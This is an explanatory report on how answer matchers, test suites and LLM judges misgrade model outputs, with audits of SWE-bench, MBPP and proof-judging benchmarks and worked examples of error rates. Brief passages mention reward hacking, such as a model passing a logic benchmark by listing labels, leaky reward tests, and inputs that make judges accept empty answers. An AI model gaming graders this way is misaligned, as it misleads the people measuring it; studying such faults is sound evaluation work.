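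Other matchers have the same kind of threshold at different values. STACK, an online system for marking mathematics exercises, has a default tolerance of 0.05, so its relative test would accept an answer that is off by one once the key reaches 20. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, a grading tool for language models, has a default relative tolerance of one billionth, so its threshold is about one billion.

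Relative tolerance is useful when the key is a decimal, because it allows rounding. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a matcher accepts 1.4142 for the square root of 2. But it also accepts 10,001 for a counting question whose answer is 10,000, where only the exact number is correct.

Mutated items can make this error much more common. Suppose 2% of the keys in a curated set are 10,000 or more, and a program then draws larger numbers, so that 30% of the mutated keys are that large. Suppose also that 10% of wrong answers are off by one, regardless of the size of the key. The matcher wrongly accepts

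- 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of wrong answers to the curated items
- 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of wrong answers to the mutated items.

If a model gets half the questions wrong, the matcher's false positives add 0.1 points to the model's measured accuracy on the curated items and 1.5 points on the mutated ones. An evaluator who checked the matcher on 200 wrong answers to curated items would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no false positives.

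According to a comment in a grading program published by the Hugging Face user hjkim00, relative tolerance significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, but the comment doesn't give the size of the effect. The program also contains an alternative rule for whole-number keys, which would reject 10,001 when the key is 10,000, but that rule is switched off.

Replacing the relative tolerance with a fixed one moves the problem to small keys. A matcher that accepts any answer within 0.05 of the key would accept 0.07 in the treasure question, where the key is a probability of 0.028672. It is safer to choose the rule for each item, with exact comparison for counts and a stated tolerance for measurements and rounded decimals.

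### From mathematics to science

Xin's rewrites show which forms a matcher can handle. To find out how many correct answers matchers reject in practice, Huang and colleagues tested three of them on responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general-science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. GPT-4o decided whether each answer agreed with the key. Two people checked 1,000 of its labels across the five datasets and agreed closely with it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance).

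The table gives each matcher's sensitivity, which Huang and colleagues call recall.

| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that each matcher accepted were correct, even in science. The matchers failed by rejecting correct answers, far more often in science than in math. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in both subjects. If VERL, which mainly compares text, never accepted a wrong answer, it would report 55% accuracy on MATH and 21% on the science questions.

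Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the more varied and less structured answers in the science dataset. For example, the answer key may be "3 hours" and a correct response may be "180 minutes". Results in mathematics also did not predict which matcher would do best in science. Qwen-Math and Math-Verify differed by at most 2 points on each mathematics dataset, but by 11 points on the science questions.

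This experiment kept the matchers and the answering model fixed, so it is direct evidence that a different set of questions can change a matcher's accuracy. It is only indirect evidence about mutated items, because the science questions are not altered versions of the mathematics questions and differ from them in subject, difficulty and answer form.

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved complex questions whose answers the rules could not match. This can distort comparisons between models. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 72% if the matcher accepts 90% of its correct answers, while a weaker model that is right 76% of the time scores 73% if the matcher accepts 96% of its correct answers.

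*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a related pattern in training. The researchers trained a small model with rewards from either Math-Verify or a language model grader. Using a strong language model as the grader mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. The researchers suggest that the choice of grader made less difference on DeepScaleR because many of its answers are plain numbers. They also compared graders on 168 responses, but selected only cases where Math-Verify disagreed with another model's verdict, so error rates on this sample would greatly overstate how often Math-Verify fails on ordinary responses.

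### Correct answers among the rejections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only responses that a matcher had rejected. They had a model answer more than 250,000 Big-Math problems four times each and graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a matcher widely used in training. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the key. Both marked the answer correct in about 87,000 cases, or 38.5%.

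The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. They did not report a similar check of the remaining rejections, so those may include more correct answers. The two language models could also agree with a wrong key, and they identified three questions where the key was wrong.

The figure is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all model responses. It also differs from the matcher's false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers the matcher rejects. At four per problem, there were about a million responses. Even if the matcher correctly accepted every response outside the 226,000, it rejected about 10% of the correct answers. The true rate may be higher, because some of the other responses were wrong or had no boxed answer.

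The share of rejections that are mistaken also rises as a model improves, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. In the earlier example of 200 responses, 12 of the grader's 84 rejections (14%) were mistakes. If the model had answered 180 questions correctly instead of 120, the same grader would have rejected 36 answers, half of them by mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that a matcher wrongly rejected 52 of a small mathematics model's answers to 500 MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones. The model's reported accuracy was therefore 10.4 points too low.

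The most common cause of false rejections in the audit by Xu and colleagues was ordinary language in the answer key or the response. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as a range written as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. A language model assigned these causes, so the breakdown is approximate. The share of rejections that were mistaken also varied by source, and it exceeded half for problems from a Chinese school mathematics collection. Xu and colleagues recover some of the wrongly rejected answers by sending rejections to a small language model, which can also make mistakes.

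### Which mutations should matter

Neither Xin, Huang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran a matcher on both original questions and mutated versions of them. What follows is an inference from their results and from how matchers work. It uses the dairy question from the start, in which 14 cans hold 12 litres each, the dairy sells 96 litres, and 72 litres are left.

| Mutation | New key | Expected effect on the matcher |
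|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question or rename the dairy | 72 | None |
| Use other whole numbers of similar size | 69 | None |
| Multiply the quantities by 1,000 | 72,000 | More wrong answers accepted if the tolerance is relative |
| Give half of the remaining milk to a neighbour | 36 | None here, but other numbers may give 34.5, which a model can write as 69/2 |
| Replace 14 with the letter n | 12n − 96 | More correct answers rejected, such as 12(n − 8) |
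| Leave out the number of cans | Cannot be determined | More correct answers rejected, because models word this in many ways |

The first two rows assume that the model still puts its final answer where the matcher looks for it. A paraphrase that drops the instruction to box the answer can cause extraction errors even though the answer key is unchanged. In the second row, if the template sometimes produces fractional answers, the matcher may do well on most variants but fail on those with fractions.

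Such failures can cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight responses per question in which checking errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (0 means that errors on the same question are unrelated, and 1 that they always occur together). The difficulty of the question may explain part of this correlation. If the form of the answer key causes the error, the checker will often wrongly reject new responses to the same question too, so averaging over more responses will not remove the error.

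An evaluator can look for these problems before any model answers the new items. They can start by comparing the old and new keys, counting how many are whole numbers, fractions, expressions or words, and how many are so large that the tolerance becomes too generous. If the new keys contain forms or sizes that the old ones did not, the evaluator can apply Xin's rewrites to them and see which ones the matcher gets wrong.

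## Test suites as graders of code

A test suite grades a program by running it, which avoids most of the notation problems of answer matching. Two correct functions will both pass even if they have hardly a line in common. But the suite checks the program only on the inputs the test writer chose, against the outputs the writer expected, and the writer can get either wrong.

### Thin suites and over-specific suites

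A program passes a suite only if it passes every test, so adding a test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. A sound test removes false positives this way, but a faulty one creates false negatives by failing correct programs.

The earlier suite for finding the second-largest number in a list was too thin, because it also accepted a function that returns the last number. Adding the test with a tie (5, 5, 4) made it over-specific, because the task doesn't mention ties.

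Real software leaves more room for both faults. SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source projects on GitHub. The model gets a problem report (an issue) and the code from before the fix, and responds with a patch, which is a set of edits. Many of the tests are older ones that check that the patch has not broken anything. The rest check the fix itself, and the project's developers wrote them for their own solution, the reference patch. If these tests require a particular error message that isn't in the issue, they will reject patches that solve the problem but word the message differently.

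### Mutation testing

Software testers measure how thorough a test suite is by deliberately breaking the reference program and checking whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing, and each broken version is called a mutant. These mutants are altered programs, not the altered questions that this report calls mutated items. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite rejects.

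The table shows five mutants of the second-largest function and what each returns on the two original tests.

| What the mutant returns | 3, 1, 2 (should give 2) | 10, 7, 8 (should give 8) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 3 | 10 | Rejected |
| Smallest number | 1 | 7 | Rejected |
| Second number in the list | 1 | 7 | Rejected |
| Second-smallest number | 2 | 8 | Accepted |
| Last number in the list | 2 | 8 | Accepted |

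The suite rejects three of the five mutants, so its mutation score is 60%. One surviving mutant returns the second-smallest number and the other returns the last. Both pass because each list in the suite has three numbers, so the second-largest is also the second-smallest, and in both lists it comes last. Adding a test that expects 7 from the list 9, 4, 7, 1 raises the score to 100%, because the two mutants return 4 and 1.

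A mutation score measures a test suite's specificity on a chosen set of wrong programs, but models may make mistakes that aren't in that set. Some edits also leave the program correct, and the tester has to leave those versions out of the count. For example, a program meant to find the second-largest number in a list is still correct if an edit makes it sort the list from high to low and take the second number.

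A test suite's mutation score doesn't measure false negatives, which are correct programs that the suite rejects. A suite that rejects every program scores 100%. To measure false negatives, the tester has to run the suite on several different correct programs and count how many it rejects.

### Adding generated tests to old tasks

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 short programming tasks. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded its tests 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts passes) by up to 19.3–28.9%. Citing EvalPlus, they also report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

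Only the tests changed, so this directly compares two graders on the same tasks. But extra tests can't raise a pass rate, and they can lower it either by catching bugs or by rejecting good programs. To find out which happened, somebody has to inspect the programs that only the new tests reject.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared the original tests for MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, with the extra tests from EvalPlus. MBPP has about 3 original tests per task, and EvalPlus generated about 105 more. Zhang had a small model write 16 programs for each task and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. This is not a false positive rate, which would be the share of incorrect programs that passed the original tests.

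The detailed inspection used a different pool of programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for passing the original MBPP tests, and collected 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. An audit using written rules and human adjudication found that 47.57% of them were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The first version of the rules gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as the audit attributed more of the failures to causes other than the program. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

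Some of the remaining failures came from programs that exceeded a time or resource limit. Others came from extra tests that rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, or required one convention where the task permits others. A test generator can easily make such mistakes. For the task of finding the second-largest number, it might produce a list with only one number, run the reference program on it, and store whatever it returns as the expected output.

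These faults were concentrated in a minority of tasks. When Zhang averaged over tasks instead of programs, the share of programs that were actually wrong rose from 47.57% to 80.8%. One faulty extra test can reject every correct solution to its task, so a few such tasks can make up much of the pool.

The original tests' errors also cluster in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang used the first set of programs to flag 77 of 250 training tasks where the original tests seemed thin. Of the programs that passed the original tests during training, 45.9% failed the extra tests on the flagged tasks, compared with 2.1% on the others. As with answer matchers, collecting more responses to the same task does not average out these errors. But an evaluator can use the same kind of low-effort check to decide which test suites to read first.

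### Tests written by a model

Changing a programming task can make its tests wrong. For example, if the new task is to find the third-largest number, the old tests reject every correct program. A model can write new tests quickly, and the simplest way to check them is to run the reference solution against them.

Many model-written tests fail on the reference solution. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests for 11 SWE-bench tasks. Each test was supposed to pass on the reference patch and fail on a particular wrong patch. Of 111 tests, 40 passed on the reference patch, 65 failed and 6 gave no verdict, a defect rate of 61.9% among the 105 tests with a verdict. Rajan examined six failures from another run and found a specific mistake in each. One test, for example, expected a function that encodes HTML characters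 to decode them.

The 61.9% is a share of tests, and it may overstate how often the model fails on a typical task. Whenever a test failed on the reference patch, the program prompted the model for a new test, so the hardest tasks probably contributed the most failures. The sample is also small, at eleven tasks.

A test that passes on the reference patch can still fail to reject a wrong one. In three runs that discarded tests that failed on the reference patch, a model endorsed 42 tests whose effect Rajan could confirm by running them. Of these, 16 also passed on the wrong patch they were meant to reject.

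*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written suites on a much larger collection of programs. The researchers gathered 82,579 patches for 619 tasks from various coding agents and used each task's official tests to sort them into 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect ones. Models then wrote test suites from the issues, and the researchers ran each suite on every patch for its task.

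| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The first two columns of results are sensitivity and specificity, with a missing verdict counted as an error. Specificity, the share of incorrect patches rejected, resembles a mutation score, except that the wrong programs are models' own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites had the highest specificity, but they also rejected about half of the correct patches. If half of a coding model's patches were correct, the pass rate measured with these suites would be 25% to 31% instead of 50%, depending on how many of the missing verdicts were for incorrect patches.

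To count as having no errors, a suite also had to fail on the original faulty code and pass on the reference patch. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites met this reference requirement for 59.3% of tasks, but many of them misjudged other patches. The no-error column uses a strict standard, because each task has about 133 patches and a single wrong verdict disqualifies a suite. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks for which models consistently wrote tests that met the reference requirement, so the results are for harder tasks than average.

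Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the tasks. On tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites accepted 79.2% of correct patches and rejected 82.6% of incorrect ones. On tasks from DeepSWE, they accepted only 34.3% of correct patches and rejected 96.8% of incorrect ones. Because the same model wrote the tests in both cases, this is direct evidence that the accuracy of generated tests can change with the set of tasks. However, the tasks and patches differed in several ways, and Lu and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

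One of their examples is an issue filed against Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored it, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also required an error when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. Requiring the error is a fault in the generated tests, but checking the order may be a fault in the official ones.

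This study used the official tests to decide which patches were correct, so the official suites have no grading errors by definition. The study therefore cannot compare model-written suites with human-written ones.

### Audits of suites that people built

Official test suites are sometimes wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened. Rajan reports that OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

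OpenAI had selected those 138 problems because models often failed them. This selection raises the rate of flawed problems, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail. The invented numbers below show how large the effect can be.

| | Flawed tests | Sound tests | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models often fail (audited) | 80 | 58 | 138 | 58% |
| Models usually pass (not audited) | 20 | 342 | 362 | 6% |
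| Whole benchmark | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |

An auditor who looked only at the first row would find 58% of the problems flawed, almost three times the benchmark's rate.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that about 82 have tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark, and the rate could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Selecting problems that models fail also tends to miss test suites that check too little, because wrong patches pass them and the problems look solved.

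OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, were broken. This estimate covers the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% figure, so comparing the two does not show that SWE-bench Pro has better tests.

Another team reviewed all 731 tasks and changed many more of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 and discarded 89, or 66% of the original set in total. This count and the earlier one use different standards, because a task can benefit from repair without being broken, and the team strengthened tests throughout the benchmark. Automated audits flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. The team also checked each repair by having somebody solve the task again without seeing the reference solution, a method called blind re-implementation. If the repaired tests reject a correct new solution, they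 are still over-specific, which a mutation score could not reveal. Even after the repairs, Rajan found tasks whose tests accept wrong patches.

The 61.9% for model-written tests and the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified are not comparable. The first is the share of individual tests that reject the reference patch, while the second is the share of problems, selected for difficulty, whose tests reject at least some correct solutions. Official tests pass on the reference patch almost by construction, so they would do far better on the first measure. None of these audits applied one standard to human-written and model-written suites for the same tasks. Zhang comes closest, with original and generated tests for the same MBPP tasks, but inspected only programs that passed the original tests and failed the generated ones.

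### Checkers for generated terminal tasks

When an entire task is generated, its tests may have to compare complicated outputs. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 3,000 tasks from 500 existing workflows, such as simulations and data-processing programs. An agent working from a command line sees some of a workflow's inputs and outputs and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The grader then runs the original workflow and the agent's program on hidden inputs and compares the results.

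The original workflow supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them. But the outputs may be tables, audio or three-dimensional shapes, so the checker needs rules for deciding when two outputs are equivalent.

The researchers tested these rules by altering correct outputs. When they changed a number, the checker accepted every change of up to 0.99 times the permitted tolerance and rejected every change of 1.01 times or more. In other tests, they replaced an output with the output for a different input, or deleted part of a shape's surface. The final checker made no errors across 35,873 altered outputs.

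This result is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues had used the same cases to tune the checker. The tolerance tests show only that the checker applies its tolerance correctly, not that the tolerance suits the task.

They then froze the checker and tested it on 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, with different kinds of alteration.

| Type of output | Correct verdict | Cases | Wrong verdicts |
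|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | Accept | 376 | 0 |
| Geometry | Accept | 24 | 6 |
| Structured data | Reject | 752 | 2 |
| Geometry | Reject | 48 | 1 |

The checker was right in 99.25% of cases overall, but it rejected 6 of the 24 valid geometry outputs, an error rate of 25% (95% interval 12% to 45%). All six described the right shape but divided its surface into different pieces, and they failed the checker's comparison of sampled points on the two surfaces. The researchers had tightened their surface checks after the earlier tests. This helped the checker catch damaged shapes but may also have made it reject valid ones.

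Two of the three wrongly accepted outputs came from circuit tasks. Both were off by one unit, which was within the relative tolerance, as with the large answer keys in mathematics.

Two people also reviewed 200 of the new cases without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker rejected 2 of the 100 outputs they agreed were valid and accepted 2 of the 100 they agreed were invalid. The review drew two cases from each of the 100 tasks, and few of the new cases involved geometry, so the 2% error rates are weak evidence of how accurate the checker is on geometry. The researchers also produced the outputs in this audit themselves. Agents may divide surfaces differently more or less often than the test cases did, so the checker could reject a larger or smaller share of the agents' correct shapes.

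## LLM judges that mark answers right or wrong

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer in a form that no rule or test covers, such as "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Its error rate depends on what it sees besides the answer, how hard the question is and which model answered.

### What the judge has to work with

In the mutated dairy question from the start, the dairy sells 96 litres of milk and gives half of the rest to a neighbour, which leaves 34.5 litres. Suppose a model ends its response with "69/2 litres".

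A judge with an answer key receives the question, the response and the stored answer, 34.5. It only has to check whether the response's answer, 69/2, equals 34.5, which takes one division.

A judge without an answer key has to solve the problem itself or find an error in the model's reasoning. If the judge overlooks the neighbour, it gets 69 and marks the correct response wrong.

A judge with a rubric might check for steps such as "subtracts the 96 litres sold" and "halves what remains". If the rubric includes the final answer, the task is close to comparing answers. If it requires only "a correct calculation", the judge has to solve the problem itself. A rubric written for the original question would also omit the neighbour, so a response that stops at 69 could meet every criterion about method.

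Giving the judge an answer key has a drawback, because the key can be wrong. If the program stored 69 by mistake, a judge that follows the key will reject the correct answer, 34.5, while a judge without a key might accept it.

### Judges that see the key

When the answer key is right, a capable judge can agree closely with people. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had 36 models answer questions from 15 existing benchmarks in multiple choice, reading comprehension and mathematics. A large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, then used the question and key to label each response right or wrong. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a random sample of the responses and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time.

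The researchers used the model's labels as the standard for testing graders that need less computation, including a matcher that looks for the words "Final answer". They also trained a small text classifier, BERT-as-a-Judge, on about a million of the labels. The table shows how often three graders agreed with the labels.

| Benchmark | Matcher | Qwen-3 14B as judge | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
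| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.1% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| GPQA (expert science) | 68.0% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 67.0% | 80.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The matcher's mistakes also changed the ranking of the models, moving Qwen-3 32B down by about 18 places out of 36 on the multiple-choice benchmarks. BERT-as-a-Judge has an advantage in this comparison, though, because the same model labelled its training data and the test answers. Any mistakes BERT-as-a-Judge learned from that model's labels would count as correct.

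Agreement can also look high when most answers are wrong. On AIME 2025, several of the weakest graders in the study scored about 85%. A grader that rejected everything would get that score if 15% of the answers were correct. In that case, BERT-as-a-Judge, which disagreed with the labels on 7.5% of the answers, could have rejected up to half of the correct ones. The 97.5% agreement between people and Nemotron is an average over easy and hard benchmarks, and it does not separate false positives from false negatives.

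Small models can grade poorly even when they are given the answer key. Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with the labels on only 50.2% of MMLU answers. Huang and colleagues tested small judges on a harder set, containing only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has no special training as a judge, accepted 59% of the correct answers in this set, and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. In many of these cases, showing that the answer equalled the key required algebra. A judge's average accuracy over all answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on such cases, because most comparisons are easy.

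Gupta and Joshi cite similar results from VerifyBench, which tests judges that see a reference answer. Although a reference answer makes judging easier, general-purpose models still lost about 20 points of accuracy on the benchmark's hard items, and the best systems lost 8.

All these results come from existing benchmarks. None of them compares one judge's accuracy on original questions and on mutated versions of them.

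### Judges that have to solve the problem

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges perform without an answer key, using 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fifteen models answered each problem 64 times and then judged a sample of the answers. The judge saw only the problem and the response. The researchers scored the verdicts against the correct answers, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it.

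Judges rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that 49.0% of correct answers were rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. These figures appear to come from GPT-4o's verdicts, so other judges may have different rates. The trend held across model families, subjects and several wordings of the judge's instructions.

Judges seem to reject correct answers mainly because they try to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's explanations, it found a mistake in the judge's solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The other 60.9% had some other cause or involved a mistake that the second model missed.

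Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught, except that two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict caught more on easier problems.

A judge that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge has chosen a wrong one. It will reject every correct response. It will also accept any wrong response that matches its own answer, which is half of them if the two wrong options are equally likely. Its sensitivity is then 0% and its specificity 50%, an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues say this is why judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems with few options.

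Using a more capable judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where a model's accuracy as a judge rose steadily with its ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at around 65%. The strongest judges in the study are now old, and newer models can solve many of the problems that those judges could not, but the same pattern would presumably appear on problems that are hard for the newer models.

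### Wrong answers from strong models

The same study kept the problems and the judge fixed but changed the model that answered. Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematics without an answer key, caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong model's mistakes did not come from a harder set of problems.

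Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or fail to give a final answer, and a judge can spot these faults without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. When a model checked 98,782 wrong responses for such surface faults, it found fewer in those from stronger models.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of the fall. If a key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Such problems are likely to pass the filter because even the best models "fail" them. They also make up a larger share of apparent mistakes for strong models, which make fewer real ones. The mathematics problems include some from GSM8K, which has known errors.

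A judge that misses more errors from strong models will exaggerate their lead. Suppose a weak model is right 50% of the time and a strong one 70%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. If it catches 68% of the weak model's mistakes and 17% of the strong model's, it reports

- 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 63.5% for the weak model
- 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.83 × 0.30 = 91.4% for the strong model.

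The true gap of 20 points becomes a reported gap of 28. But when two models are equally strong, the judge accepts nearly every answer from both, so the reported gap almost disappears.

### If mutation makes the items harder

Zhou and colleagues did not mutate any items, but their results suggest that if a mutation makes problems harder, a judge without an answer key should reject more correct answers. The model being graded should also make more mistakes, and if that model is strong, the judge would miss many of them.

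The table uses invented numbers that are less extreme than the worst rates in the study. The share of wrong answers accepted stays the same because difficulty had no consistent effect on it.

| | Original items | Harder mutated items |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted | 98% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 70% |
| Reported accuracy | 95.2% | 70% |

The reported drop of 25 points is fairly close to the true drop of 30, but only by coincidence. On the mutated items, the judge accepts 70% of both right and wrong answers, so every model would score 70%. A researcher who looked only at the average score would not notice this.

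Mutated items may also mislead the judge and the answering model in the same way. If both carry over a step from the original solution that no longer works, the judge will accept the wrong answer.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by having a program compute an answer key for each mutated item and showing it to the judge. But Cheng and colleagues found in their audit that keys for harder variants can be faulty. A practical compromise is to grade with the key and have a person check the items where a judge without the key disagrees with it. This would not catch a mistake that the key and the judge share.

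### Which way graders tend to err

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In the test on 500 MATH problems described earlier, the matcher scored the model about 10 points too low. An LLM judge in the same study wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. If these are shares of all answers, the judge scored the model about 17 points too high.

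Some graders go the other way. Gupta and Joshi list several exceptions:

- AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect responses were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot.
- Test suites written by a model often reject correct programs, as the audits of code graders showed, while human-written suites tend to accept wrong ones.
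- Fixed rules accept too much if they check only a stand-in for the real goal. In a logic benchmark, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker looked only at the labels they predicted. One model simply listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

The paper concludes that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what the grader checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model.

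Recent judges differ widely even on the same material. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to judge 888 model-written, university-level proofs. Experts had labelled each proof as valid or invalid.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% |
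| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of them but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. In 94 of its 95 wrongful rejections, it was too strict, such as by treating a customary omission or unusual notation as a serious error.

These rates overstate how often the judges would fail on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept proofs on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated attempts. The judges also had to assess a whole argument, which is harder than checking a final answer.

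Kong and colleagues also compared how well models judge proofs with how well they write them, using 31 of the harder problems. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but also to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Choosing the best problem-solver as the judge may therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

An evaluator can also change the balance between accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones by asking the same judge several times. The researchers trained their own judge and accepted a proof only if all eight of the judge's verdicts were positive. On 94 proofs held back from training, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

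Judges that apply rubrics also tend to accept too much. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. The study measured these rates against a panel of stronger models, so they exclude any mistakes the panel shared with the judge. They also exclude faults in the rubric, which a better judge would still apply. The survey also reports that some inputs can make judges accept answers with no content.

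### Human-written and model-generated text

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) offers the most extensive comparison of how judges assess human-written and model-generated text. Its benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 datasets with more than 70,000 pieces of text that people had already rated. Some datasets contain human-written text rated for properties such as grammar, while others contain model-generated translations, summaries or replies rated for quality. Eleven models then rated the same texts, mostly using the human raters' instructions.

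The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categorical ratings, such as yes or no, and with Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. Spearman's correlation compares how two raters rank the texts and equals 1 if the order is identical. Across all datasets, GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50. By both measures, every model they compared agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on model-generated text.

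The origin of the text may not be the cause, because the tasks differ too. In one dataset, non-experts rated how plausible a reply was in a telephone conversation between people, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.66. In another, experts rated machine translations from English into German, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.22. Besides the origin of the text, the datasets differ in the property rated and the raters' expertise. Expertise itself matters, as all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings.

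Agreement also varies widely among items of the same origin. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.63 for an older set of English–German machine translations, nearly three times as high as for the newer set.

Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that models may be biased towards text like their own, but lower agreement is weak evidence for this. A judge that added one point to every machine translation would keep the same ranking and therefore the same correlation, while a judge that ranked them at random would have zero correlation without any favouritism.

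The comparison is also indirect for generated and mutated items because it varies who wrote the text being judged, whereas a generated benchmark changes who wrote the question. In most evaluations, a model writes the response whether or not the question was generated.

### When one model family writes, answers and judges

A developer can use one model to write the questions and keys, a related model to answer the questions, and a third related model to judge the answers. Suppose all three treat every fourth year as a leap year, without exception. The first writes a question about the number of days in 1900 and stores 366 as the key. The second answers 366, and the judge marks it correct. The correct answer is 365, but nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. A judge from another model family might catch the error, especially if it were not given the key.

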